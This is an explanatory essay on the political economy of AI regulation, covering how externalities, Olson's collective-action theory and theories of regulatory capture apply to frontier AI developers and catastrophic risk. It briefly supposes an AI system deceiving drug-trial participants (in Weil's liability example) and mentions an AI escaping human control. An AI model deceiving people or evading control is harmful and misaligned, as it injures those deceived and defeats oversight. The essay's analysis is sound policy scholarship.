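# Concentrated gains and diffuse risks in the political economy of AI regulation

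## The argument and the ideas it uses

The political economy of AI regulation is the study of who gains and loses from rules on artificial intelligence, and how those gains and losses shape the rules governments adopt. Much of it concerns frontier developers, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their systems earn large revenues, but many researchers believe these systems also carry a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death, lasting loss of human control or comparable harm. Safety rules would protect everyone, but would cost the developers and their investors money.

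An old theory in political science predicts that when a few people stand to gain and the risks are spread across many, policy will favor the few. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* applies this theory to AI, arguing that the parties with the most leverage to regulate have the least interest in doing so, and vice versa. Whether this is right depends on a chain of claims, some much better supported than others.

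### Four terms and one brickworks

Suppose a brickworks near a town burns cheap coal. The smoke costs each of 5,000 households $100 a year in laundry and doctor's bills, or $500,000 in all. A filter would cost the owner $200,000 a year. The town as a whole would be better off with the filter, but the owner does not install it because he would have to pay for it, while the households pay for the damage from the smoke.

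The smoke damage is an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who have no say in it and that the price does not reflect. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) explains the standard result that producers make too much of a good when part of its cost falls on others. In this case bricks are too cheap, so the town gets too many bricks and too much smoke.

Clean air is a public good, meaning that everyone in a group benefits from it whether or not they contributed. Nobody can exclude a resident from it, and one person's breathing leaves no less for others. A town ordinance requiring the filter is a public good for the same reasons, so the campaign to pass it produces one too. A resident who stays home while the neighbors collect signatures will still breathe the cleaner air if they succeed. Staying home is free riding, which means leaving others to provide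 a public good that one will enjoy anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, this difficulty is implicit in what Thomas Hobbes wrote about the authority of the state, and David Hume later stated it explicitly as a general problem. Hume observed that two neighbors can easily agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the project will fail without him, but a thousand neighbors cannot because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

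Now suppose that the ordinance passes anyway and the council has to set a smoke limit. It employs no engineer, so it asks the engineer at the brickworks, who proposes a limit that his own kilns already meet and a small rival's cannot. This is regulatory capture, policy that serves the regulated firms at the public's expense because of the firms' influence. By this definition, a rule that firms like is not capture if it also serves the public, and neither is a bad rule that officials wrote out of ignorance. Some writers use the term more widely; *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, extends it to rules that serve any special interest group.

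### What a developer pays for

Unlike the brickworks, which does damage every day, a frontier developer imposes a risk of damage, and nobody knows how large that risk is. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the probability of an extinction-level event caused by AI at 5 percent. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) calls such estimates inherently speculative but still classes catastrophic risk as a potential externality, because firms capture the gains from frontier development and do not price the risk into their decisions about scaling and release.

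How much of the harm is external depends on its size. Friedman's example of scale is the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion that caused a loss of that size could pay only about 6 percent of it, and the victims would bear the rest. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and its owners have no financial reason to guard against the part of a loss that it could not pay.

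Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, doubts that this is the main problem. He asks which companies could meet a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could do so comfortably, many start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have managed by raising more capital. He used finances from mid-2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have grown enormously since. Trout also asks whether the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against an accident. He guesses that they would not, because the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders matter more. Trout works for an AI insurance company and favors an insurance mandate, but the point about size holds regardless. The largest developers could pay for an accident costing tens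 of billions but not one costing trillions, which is the kind that the argument about catastrophic risk depends on.

There is a natural objection here. If a catastrophe killed everyone, it would kill the developer's shareholders too, so surely they have reason enough for care? *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which competition cancels that reason. Two firms race to deploy a system worth V. Deployment costs I, the system proves safe with probability π, and the firm that comes second still gets a share S of the value. A failure costs each firm D, whichever of them caused it. The leader can then expect

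(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The term in D is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a firm compares leading with following, however large D is. The firm deploys once V exceeds I / [π(1 − 2S)]. A liability P that only the deploying firm pays does not cancel, and it raises the threshold to [I + (1 − π)P] / [π(1 − 2S)]. This result assumes that holding back leaves the danger unchanged, because the rival will go ahead just as recklessly. A firm that believed its restraint would make the world safer would have to include D in the comparison.

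### Tax, liability and safety rules

The textbook remedy for an externality is to make whoever causes it pay. In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed a tax equal to the harm done to others. This suits carbon dioxide because each ton has the same effect on the climate, and economists can estimate that effect. It suits AI less well because, as Weil (2024) points out in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the danger added by a particular action of an AI company is far less transparent, so the tax authority wouldn't know what rate to charge.

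Weil prefers liability, the duty to compensate people whom one has harmed. Ordinary damages fail for the largest harms, because the company may be bankrupt or the legal system too badly damaged to collect them. He therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 plaintiffs should receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. The developer would then pay for the risk before any catastrophe, while it still had the money. Weil admits that the scheme does little if no near miss comes first.

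The remaining remedy is a safety rule, such as a legal requirement to test a model or to withhold it until certain safeguards are in place. The state has to know what to require, and Friedman argues that AI develops too quickly for either regulators' expertise or the procedures they must follow to keep up.

A new tax needs a statute, and in practice an enforceable safety rule does too. Liability is a partial exception because state judges develop much of the law of damages themselves, and Weil thinks they have the power to adopt his reform. But existing doctrine requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and judges dislike awards many times larger than the compensation (200 times in his example), so he wants legislatures to settle the matter early.

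The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that those who suffer from an externality can sometimes bargain with those who cause it, without government involvement. A landlord might pay the brickworks to burn less coal and recover the money in higher rents. Helbling writes that such a bargain requires clear property rights, low negotiating costs, and no uncertainty or lopsided information. Catastrophic AI risk meets none of these conditions. Billions of people are exposed, some of them not yet born, and the developer knows more about its models than they do. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that managed shared natural resources without state regulation or private ownership, but there the people overusing the resource were mostly the same people who would suffer for it.

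In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that the existing general law of injury, contract and fraud can handle new technologies, and that special statutes usually make matters worse. This is a serious position on defamation by chatbots or deceptive app design, but it is hard to see how it applies to a harm that no defendant could pay for.

### The argument in numbered form

With these pieces in place, the argument runs as follows.

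1. A frontier developer that releases a risky system keeps the revenue, while most of the possible catastrophic harm falls on others.
2. Markets and private bargains will not make the developer take that harm into account. Only policy can.
3. Policy responds to organized pressure.
4. Those who lose from a safety rule are few and have large stakes, so they organize.
5. Those who gain from it are very many, and each has a negligible influence on the outcome, so for the most part they do not organize.
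6. Therefore the rule will be absent, weak or late.

Premises 1 and 2 are about AI. They would fail if the risk were imaginary, or if developers already had sufficient reason to avoid it. Premise 3 is about politicians and officials, and it would be false of a legislature that simply followed public opinion, whether or not the public was organized. Premises 4 and 5 are about organizing and draw on the work of the economist Mancur Olson. They can be false even if the other premises are true, because the developers may disagree about the rule, or a foundation may pay for a campaign that the public would never have funded. Someone who thinks AI is harmless and someone who thinks voters are powerful would both reject the conclusion, but for different reasons, so evidence against one view doesn't count against the other.

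Premise 4 describes a concentrated interest, a stake held by few actors, each of whom gains or loses a great deal. Premise 5 describes a diffuse interest. It is diffuse because no one's own effort noticeably changes the outcome, even when the stake is a life. Dickinson, like most writers on the subject, says that each voter has comparatively little at stake in a law governing an industry, which is true of a sugar tariff that adds a few dollars to the grocery bill but not of a catastrophe that might kill the voter. Still, a person with a great deal to lose may become angry or frightened in a way that nobody does about a sugar tariff, so the theory is less certain here than in the cases for which economists built it.

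The costs of regulation are also easier to see than its benefits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that firms lobby against the costs of data-protection law, which show up in their accounts, while nobody lobbies for its benefits that show up in no one's accounts. An averted catastrophe is an extreme case of such a benefit, since no one will ever know that it was averted.

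### Bias and total victory

The theory implies that outcomes will be biased toward industry, compared with the rules a government would adopt if it weighed everyone's interests equally. It does not imply that industry will win every fight, though people who state the theory often draw that much stronger conclusion. Its premises imply that the public will put in some effort, though less than its interests warrant, and they allow for politicians to respond to things other than organized pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Olson himself claims that tightly knit minorities will *tend* to be overrepresented. The economist George Stigler made capture famous by arguing that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation and benefit from it. On Dickinson's reading, this does not make all regulation futile.

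Privacy law shows that regulation can be biased toward an industry without giving it everything it wants. California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in 2018 because a wealthy real estate developer was threatening to put a stricter measure directly to the voters. According to Dickinson, legislators hurried to forestall him and relied in part on language from lobbyists and industry insiders. The companies influenced the text but could not prevent a law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites an estimate that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1 per cent. But smaller firms bore a disproportionate share of the burden, and even a strict rule can help the largest companies if it burdens their competitors more.

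One safety law passing or one bill failing is therefore not enough to refute or confirm the theory. Governments also hold back for reasons other than industry pressure. Just Security notes that most states fear driving innovation elsewhere, and a minister may have that fear without being lobbied. Detecting bias requires some idea of what rule would have passed without the pressure, which one could get, for instance, by comparing a bill's text before and after companies lobbied on it.

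### American bills and campaign money

Most frontier developers are American, so the details of American lawmaking matter. A member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces a bill, which goes to a committee, and most bills go no further. Both chambers must then pass the same text. In the Senate, a minority can prolong debate indefinitely by filibuster, and ending the debate usually takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. State legislatures use a broadly similar process, with a governor in place of the president.

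A veto point is a stage at which someone can stop a bill. Supporters have to get a bill past every veto point, while opponents need to block it at only one, which favors those who prefer the current law. Faivre and Cen note an exception: Congress can pass major tax and spending measures by simple majority through budget reconciliation. A tax on AI could therefore avoid the filibuster, though they warn that lobbying may weaken the tax while Congress is designing it.

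Veto points also hinder companies when they want a new law. The main example is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress may replace differing state rules with one national standard, strict or lax, or it may bar states from regulating something without replacing their rules. A developer facing many state bills has a reason to want preemption, but it must get the measure through the same committees and past the same filibuster.

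Federal law limits what a donor may give directly to a candidate, but a super PAC (political action committee) may raise unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions. It may spend the money on advertisements for or against candidates, provided that it neither gives money to candidates nor coordinates its spending with them. It must disclose its donors to the Federal Election Commission. Nonprofits classed as social welfare organizations under the tax code generally need not name their donors to the public. They may lobby without limit and may also spend on elections, so long as electoral politics is not their primary activity. They may also give to a super PAC, whose filings then list the nonprofit but not the people or companies that funded it.

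## Why small groups organize and large groups do not

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that the members of a large group will generally not act for their common benefit, even if they are all rational, agree on the aim and would gain from achieving it. Most mid-twentieth-century American political scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would act together to further it, and they saw politics as bargaining among such groups, a view called pluralism. The journalist Jonathan Rauch, quoted in Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013), credits the book with displacing pluralism as the leading theory of its day. Its argument is also the source of the claims that AI developers will organize against safety rules and that the public will not organize for them.

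### When one member will pay for everyone

Take a group that wants some public good. Call the cost of the good C and its value to the whole group G. A particular member receives a fraction F of that value. If he paid the entire cost himself he would gain F × G and lose C, so he comes out ahead when F × G is greater than C, or

F > C / G.

A member who gets a quarter of the benefit from a public good will pay its full cost if the group as a whole values the good at more than four times that cost. Olson presumes that a group with such a member will get the good, since one person's self-interest is enough to provide it.

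Suppose a proposed safety rule would cost five frontier developers $2 billion each, and a $100 million campaign would have a 10 percent chance of blocking it. The campaign is worth $200 million to each firm and $1 billion to the five together. F is 0.2 and C / G is 0.1, so any one firm would gain by paying for the whole campaign alone.

Suppose also that the rule is worth $50 billion to the country's 130 million households, or about $385 each. That is five times what it costs the firms. For the same $100 million, its supporters could run a campaign that raised the chance of passage by 10 percentage points, which would be worth $5 billion to the households, or fifty times the campaign's cost. If every household gave 77 cents, each could expect about $38 in return. But no household will pay $100 million to get $38, and a selfish one won't even give 77 cents. Its contribution would raise the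 chance of passage by less than one in a billion, which is worth about three hundred-thousandths of a cent to it, so it is better off keeping the money whatever the other households do.

The firms have a milder version of the same problem, because a firm that pays alone will stop too soon. Suppose that the first $100 million of campaigning raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, the second by 6, the third by 4, the fourth by 2 and the fifth by half a point. A firm with $2 billion at stake will pay for the second $100 million (worth $120 million to it) but not the third (worth $80 million). The five firms together would gain from the third and fourth as well.

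If the firms differ in size, so that one stands to lose $4 billion and the other four $1.5 billion each, the large firm will pay for the third $100 million, since 4 points are worth $160 million to it. Each small firm would have paid for the first $100 million if nobody else had, but once the large firm has spent $300 million, the small ones have no reason to add anything. Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggests that it helps explain why large countries seem to bear more than their share of the cost of NATO. An industry with one dominant firm should therefore lobby more than one whose firms are equal in size, and its smaller members should get much of the benefit without paying.

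### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson calls a group privileged if at least one member would gain by paying for the public good alone. The five developers are a privileged group. They could still fail to act if each waited for another to go first, but Olson doubts that all of them would keep making that mistake.

If the same $10 billion were split equally among twenty firms, each would expect only $50 million from a $100 million campaign, so none would pay for it alone. They could still share the cost at $5 million each. If one firm stopped paying, the other nineteen would notice their costs rise and might stop too, which gives each firm some reason to keep paying. An intermediate group like this needs at least a tacit agreement to act, and the theory doesn't determine whether it will reach one.

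The households are a latent group, one so large that nobody notices whether any particular member contributes. As a group grows, each member's share of the gain shrinks, and it becomes less likely that a few members would gain enough to bear the whole cost themselves. It also takes more money and effort to find the members, bargain with them and run an organization, and much of this is spent before the group has achieved anything. Olson assumes that members agree completely, to show that even perfect agreement would not be enough. Americans disagree about how dangerous AI is, which is a further obstacle that Olson does not account for.

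Olson's evidence for the advantage of small groups comes partly from the trade associations of his day. Of 421 associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members, and the median membership was between 24 and 50. A single company with a problem of its own does not need an association, because it can hire a lobbyist itself. But Olson did not think business as a whole had undue power, because the business community is itself a latent group. In the National Association of Manufacturers, which claimed to speak for thousands of companies, about 5 percent of the members paid half the costs, and the association often failed to stop bills it opposed. Particular industries won tariffs and tax loopholes, while business in general could not prevent progressive taxation or the growth of social welfare programs.

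If the same pattern holds for AI, developers should do best on narrow provisions that matter mainly to them, such as the threshold above which a model needs testing. They should do worse when an issue divides the whole country and other large organizations join in. The many thousands of companies that only use AI are in much the same position as the general public.

### How large groups organize anyway

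Olson explains the large organizations that do exist by selective incentives, which are rewards only for those who contribute or penalties only for those who do not. The higher wages a union wins are a public good among the workers in an industry, since even those who never joined receive them. He attributes the survival of large national unions mainly to compulsory membership, which made a previously voluntary contribution a condition of having the job.

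The history of the American Farm Bureau Federation, a farmers' lobby, suggests that farmers joined for private benefits rather than for its lobbying. From 1914 the federal government and the states shared the cost of county agents, who taught farmers better methods. Many states would pay for an agent only where farmers had formed an association, and the agent then helped its members first. By 1921 the federation had 466,000 members. An agreement soon afterwards limited what the agents could do for the federation, which reduced the private benefit of joining, and by 1933 membership had fallen to 163,000. In those same years the federation's lobbying was winning laws that farmers liked, so membership should have risen if farmers had been joining for the lobbying.

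Olson concludes that the political strength of large groups is usually a by-product of something else they do. *Olson's Logic of Collective Action*, a review essay written fifty years after the book, describes the mechanism as a firm that sells a private good and spends the profits on a public one. But a competitor that doesn't lobby could sell the same magazine or insurance policy for less. The method therefore works best for an organization with an advantage that others can't copy, such as the Farm Bureau's county agents.

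Selective incentives can be social as well as financial, because people want the respect of their friends and dislike being shunned. Olson thought that social pressure works only among people who know one another, so a large group can use it only by dividing into small local chapters. He allowed that constant propaganda might create similar pressure among strangers, but objected that a group must already be organized to pay for it. That objection is weaker now that anyone can reach a large audience online at almost no cost.

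A campaign for AI safety can offer its supporters companionship and perhaps a career, but nothing that most households would buy for its own sake. An association of developers can give its members technical advice, market information and introductions, and they had more reason to join even without these benefits.

### How much each person has at stake

The households in the example stand to gain only $385 each. By a rough calculation, a person's stake in a catastrophic risk is much larger. Suppose an American has a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, and a safety rule would cut that risk by a tenth, to 0.9 percent. Economists price such reductions with the value of a statistical life, the total that many people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) reports that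 US agencies routinely use $10 million or more. At $10 million, a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point is worth $10,000 to each person. For 330 million Americans, that comes to $3.3 trillion, or 330 times what the rule in the example would cost the developers.

Suppose this person gives $100 to a $100 million campaign with a 10 percent chance of getting the rule passed. If each dollar contributes equally, the gift raises the chance of passage by one in ten million. Multiplying that by $10,000 gives the donor an expected return of a tenth of a cent.

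Raising the stakes hardly helps. Someone who would certainly die without the rule and certainly live with it, and who valued his life at $10 million, would get back an expected $1 for his $100. To break even, he would need a stake of $1 billion. His negligible influence on the outcome is therefore enough to stop a self-interested person from contributing, almost regardless of how much he has to lose. Olson mentions an exception in a footnote. If members of a mass movement expect utopia and value it infinitely, even a minute share of the benefit exceeds any sacrifice. The same argument would apply to avoiding extinction only if people valued their own survival infinitely, and in practice they do not, since they accept the risk of driving.

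But a donor who values other people's gains as much as his own would count about $330,000 in expected benefits from the same $100. His F in the formula is 1, because he counts the whole group's gain. Even a donor who valued a dollar to a stranger only 1/3,300 as much as a dollar to himself would break even.

Olson would not have accepted this. He claimed that even a person who ignored his own interests entirely would not rationally contribute to a large group's public good, because nobody would notice the effect, and he compared such a person to a man trying to hold back a flood with a pail. The comparison fails here because, although each American gains only a tenth of a cent from the $100, there are 330 million such gains, and an altruist has no reason to ignore them for being small. Olson concedes elsewhere in the book that his theory is not sufficient for philanthropic lobbies, which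 speak for people other than their own supporters. The theory gives a strong reason to doubt that the public will pay for its own protection, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a wealthy donor or foundation will pay on its behalf.

The $330,000 figure depends on several guesses, and the price of political success is probably the least certain. If the campaign were a thousand times less effective, the gift would still return $330. Another guess is the value of a life, which the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner set at only $50,000 in his book on catastrophes, on the premise that people would pay almost nothing to avoid very unlikely events. At that value the gift returns $1,650, and the rule is worth $16.5 billion to the country, still more than it costs the five firms. Wiener pointed out in a 2005 review of the book that economic theory doesn't support so low a figure, because the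 value of a statistical life barely changes as a small risk becomes smaller. If the risk is imaginary, or the rule would do nothing to reduce it, the gift returns nothing.

### What everyone together should spend

Jones does not ask what one person should give. He asks what share of its income a society should spend on reducing a one-time existential risk from AI. Writing s for that share, his condition is

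s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here δ is the risk, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The last term, v, is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Since the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, a life worth $10 million gives a v of about 180. With a risk of 1 percent and an η of only 0.01, the right-hand side comes to 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP.

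That is his cautious illustration. His main model covers ten years and assumes that at most half of the 1 percent risk can be removed, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that part. The optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP each year. He also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. These results are sensitive to how well safety spending works, which he has to assume rather than measure. They still support his more modest conclusion that the mortality risk to people now alive could justify spending large sums.

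Jones calls his baseline selfish because it puts no value on future generations, but it assumes that everyone pays together. In his model, spending nothing is best only when the effectiveness of spending, multiplied by the value of the lives it could save, is below 1. In the baseline this product is about 3. If one person among 330 million decides alone, his dollar buys only a 330-millionth as much protection as it would if everyone else added a dollar too. The product then falls to about one hundred-millionth, so his best choice is to give nothing. The same people would vote for a tax that made all of them pay.

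His benchmark is the coronavirus pandemic, when Americans in effect gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. The comparison works for the size of the stake but not for the individual's incentive to act. A person who stayed home in 2020 lowered his own chance of infection, whatever the neighbors did, but nobody can lower his own exposure to an AI catastrophe in that way.

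### Ignorance and neglect

People have to know a bill exists before they can give money or write to a senator about it. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that most voters have little reason to find out, an idea now known as rational ignorance. Suppose two candidates differ on AI safety and electing the better one is worth $10,000 to a voter. If his vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election, learning which candidate to prefer is worth a tenth of a cent to him, and it might take him several evenings. According to Resilience's summary, this view implies that citizens have too little incentive to become informed or even to vote.

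Olson observed that a typical participant in a large meeting will not study the papers carefully, because his efforts are unlikely to change the decision. But a developer with $2 billion at stake can easily afford to pay someone to read every amendment. Firms therefore know more about a rule than the people it protects, and they have more reason to act on what they know.

Yet millions of people do vote. Olson argues that voting takes so little effort that many people disregard the effort. He cites Samuel Johnson, who said that most of the English would restore the exiled Stuart kings if a vote alone could do it, but would not give twenty shillings to bring it about. The same may be true of AI safety, where many members of a latent group will vote because it takes little effort, but few will do the reading needed to decide how.

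*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) adds reasons that concern rare catastrophes. Its title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by taking more. Communities can learn to prevent that because they see warning signs, as when fish become scarce and prices rise before a fishery is empty. A rare catastrophe may come without such signs.

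His first reason is what he calls the unavailability heuristic. People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can remember examples, and there are no examples of a catastrophe that has never happened. He also describes mass numbing, in which concern fails to grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a billion deaths may move people no more than a thousand. His last reason is underdeterrence, which means that the threat of damages does little to restrain a judgment-proof company.

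Wiener defends precautionary rules on the ground that a society cannot learn from a catastrophe it has not yet suffered, or would not survive. He thinks this is a better reason than uncertainty, which people often cite, because nearly every danger is uncertain, and for most of them a society can wait for the first accidents and adjust. How far his argument applies to AI depends on whether lesser accidents come first and resemble the catastrophe closely enough to learn from. Unlike an asteroid strike, an AI catastrophe might follow smaller disasters of that kind.

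These biases affect altruists as well as selfish people. A donor whose $100 produces $330,000 of benefit has to multiply a tenth of a cent by 330 million people and then care about the total, and mass numbing is a failure to do that. The biases may also be easier to remove than the incentive to free ride, because a frightening accident could make the danger vivid to everyone overnight and still leave each person with a one-in-ten-million influence on the law.

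Some evidence points the other way. Wiener holds that experts worry more than the public about this class of risk, but his earlier review mentions research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others finding that people sometimes neglect routine risks and exaggerate rare and dreaded ones. An AI system escaping human control would be both rare and dreaded, and the theory does not establish whether people will neglect or exaggerate this risk.

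### Does size matter as much as Olson thought?

Many scholars accept that free riding is a problem but reject Olson's claim that larger groups do worse. The disagreement is partly about what "worse" means. In 1974 the political scientist John Chamberlin showed that a larger group may well provide more of a public good like clean air in total, even though each member gives less.

An example shows how Olson and Chamberlin can both be right. Suppose each member of a group has $100 to divide between themselves and a common fund, and values a 1 percent increase in the fund as much as a 1 percent increase in what they keep. If each takes the others' gifts as given, two members will give about $33 each, for a fund of $67, and a hundred members will give about 99 cents each, for a fund of $99. The larger group provides more, but the best total for everyone would be $100 for the pair and $5,000 for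 the hundred, so the pair raises two-thirds of the best total and the hundred raise 2 percent. The fund stays below $100 however many people join. Chamberlin's result therefore corrects Olson's wording but gives little reason to expect 130 million households to organize, especially since an organization has costs to meet before it can achieve anything.

Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, raise a more serious difficulty. In their model, groups compete, and the burden of lobbying on each member rises faster than the member's effort. If the burden rises at least as steeply as the square of effort, so that doubling the effort at least quadruples the burden, larger groups are more effective however private the prize. If it rises less steeply, larger groups are still more effective when the prize is public enough.

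When each further contribution is harder to make than the last, many people doing a little can accomplish with far less effort what a few people could do only with great exertion. Spending one evening writing to a representative is easy for most people, but the twentieth such evening in a month is much harder. By contrast, a wealthy company can give its thousandth dollar about as easily as its first. A large public should therefore be strongest where the contribution is a vote, a signature or a short letter, and weakest where it is cash or technical expertise, both of which safety legislation needs in large amounts.

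The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell offer a third criticism. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), they maintain that close technical analysis does not support the argument about group size. They argue that the effect of size depends on jointness of supply, meaning the extent to which a good costs the same however many people share it. A picnic for a thousand costs more than a picnic for ten, but a campaign for a safety law costs about the same whether the law protects a thousand people or 330 million. For goods like the campaign, a larger population helps because it is likely to contain more people with unusual wealth or commitment. The group needs only enough of these people to start, which Marwell and Oliver call a critical mass. Donations of $100,000 each from a thousand people, or about three Americans in a million, would pay for the campaign in the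 example.

This is a good argument that a public campaign does not need the public to pay for it, but it does not show that self-interest will lead three in a million people to pay. A billionaire who paid the full $100 million would have a 10 percent chance of cutting his own risk of death by a tenth of a percentage point. He would have to value his life at $1 trillion for that to be worthwhile for himself alone. The critical mass has to consist of people who care what happens to others, or who get something else out of the campaign.

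Field evidence also suggests that smaller groups are not always better at organizing. *Group Size and Collective Action* examines 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas whose residents jointly guard their forests, and finds that medium-sized villages did much better than small or large ones. Perhaps a small village has too few people to share the cost of a guard. But even the large villages are far smaller than a national electorate, so the finding applies more to intermediate groups than to latent ones.

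Some very large groups have won protection. Wiener cites the Clean Air Act and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals destroying the ozone layer. He reasons that either Olson's theory is wrong or these apparently public-spirited measures served special interests. A less drastic possibility is that the theory describes a bias that is sometimes too weak to decide the outcome.

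### The users and shareholders of AI companies

The gains from AI are also less concentrated than the example suggests. Millions of people use AI systems and get more out of them than they pay. Many also own a small part of the companies through pension or index funds. A safety rule that delayed a useful product or lowered a share price would hurt some of the households it protected.

This changes the totals for both sides. The $50 billion that the rule is worth to households must be net of what they lose as users. If those losses exceeded the gain in safety, the public would be better off if the developers won, and the developers' victory would not be an example of policy failing the public.

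Users and small shareholders may have no say in what a company lobbies for. Olson treats the owners of a large corporation as a latent group. A typical shareholder has almost no chance of removing the managers, and most of the benefit would go to other shareholders if he succeeded. If a safety rule would reduce the value of a woman's pension by $500 but give her a reduction in risk worth $10,000, she would want the company to support it. But she has no more influence over the company than over Congress. Its managers and largest owners will decide what it lobbies for, and they may stand to lose far more than $500.

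Opposition to a rule is also no harder to organize when it includes people who would each lose only a little. The developers, shareholders and users who would lose from the rule form one very unequal group, and an unequal group is more likely to act than a group of equals. Each developer has enough at stake to pay for the campaign alone, so a user who wants the next model without delay can leave the lobbying to the developers.

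## How organized pressure becomes policy

Olson's theory predicts who will put pressure on a government. But a group that has raised money and hired lobbyists still has to get favorable policy from officials who want to keep their jobs. Economists have developed several theories of that exchange since 1971. In the first, industry nearly always gets the policy it wants, and the later ones explain why it often gets less than it wants.

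### Stigler, Peltzman and Becker

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (Stigler, 1971) treats regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. Economists had tended to assume that governments regulate to correct market failures such as pollution. A government can tax, subsidize, forbid and compel, which makes it useful to almost any industry. An industry will often prefer a rule that keeps out competitors to a cash subsidy, because the subsidy would attract newcomers who take a share of it. Politicians need votes and money, which the industry can offer. ProMarket (2021) lists lobbying, campaign finance and jobs after leaving office among the ways industries obtain favorable regulation. Stigler accepted Olson's argument about small groups, so he expected producers to win against their customers.

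Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers have linked it with his name ever since. Capture does not require bribery. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) note in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that it often works through the industry's greater expertise, officials who move between government and industry, and influence over which questions reach the agenda.

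Stigler mainly explained why industries obtain regulation they want, whereas the argument about catastrophic risk is that developers will block regulation they do not want. The same political advantages would help with both. A developer could oppose a rule while it still seems possible to stop, and then try to shape it so that smaller rivals struggle to comply.

A fiftieth-anniversary essay on ProMarket lists five weaknesses in Stigler's article, the first being that he overclaims. Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) had already explained why an industry would rarely get everything it wanted. A politician who sets a product's price can raise it to increase the industry's profits and therefore its support, but a higher price also annoys customers, who vote. The politician raises the price until a further increase would lose as much support from customers as it gained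 from the industry. The price ends up above the competitive level but below the one a monopolist would choose. Some of what the industry contributes also has to go toward quieting the opposition, which limits its gains further.

The same reasoning applies to weakening a safety rule. Shortening a required test by a week might lose a politician almost no votes, while abolishing all testing might lose many, so he stops somewhere in between. But voters restrain him only if they notice the change. Peltzman's customers see the price whenever they buy the product, but nobody sees his own exposure to a catastrophic risk go up.

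In later work, Peltzman observed that even rules that improve health or safety can favor large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two of his examples. Established drug companies can afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective, as American rules require, much more easily than small innovators can, and the bank safety rules of 2010 led many smaller banks to close. Neither example shows that patients or depositors would be better off without the rules. Dickinson expects a similar effect in AI, where he thinks the largest technology companies will shape the rules meant to restrain them.

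In 1983, the economist Gary Becker shifted attention from the politician to the contest between groups. Suppose the developers want to remove a safeguard that costs them $1 billion a year. If removing it would cost the public $1.1 billion, the public has slightly more at stake than the developers, but if it would cost $5 billion, the public has five times as much at stake. Becker concluded that more wasteful policies provoke stronger opposition. A rule that corrects a real market failure should then have a political advantage, because its beneficiaries gain more than others lose.

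That would favor safety rules, but people with a stake in a rule create political pressure only if they act. A self-interested household will free ride whether removing the safeguard costs it $8 or $38. Becker held that a group's success depends on how well it controls free riding compared with its opponents. His mechanism might help an existing advocacy group raise more money against a worse proposal, but it does little where no group exists.

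### Wilson's four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that any single theory could cover all regulation. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) he sorted policies by whether people perceive the costs and the benefits as concentrated or diffuse.

| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest-group politics, such as labor law, where unions face employers | Entrepreneurial politics, such as car safety standards |
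| **Diffuse costs** | Client politics, such as a sugar tariff | Majoritarian politics, such as public pensions |

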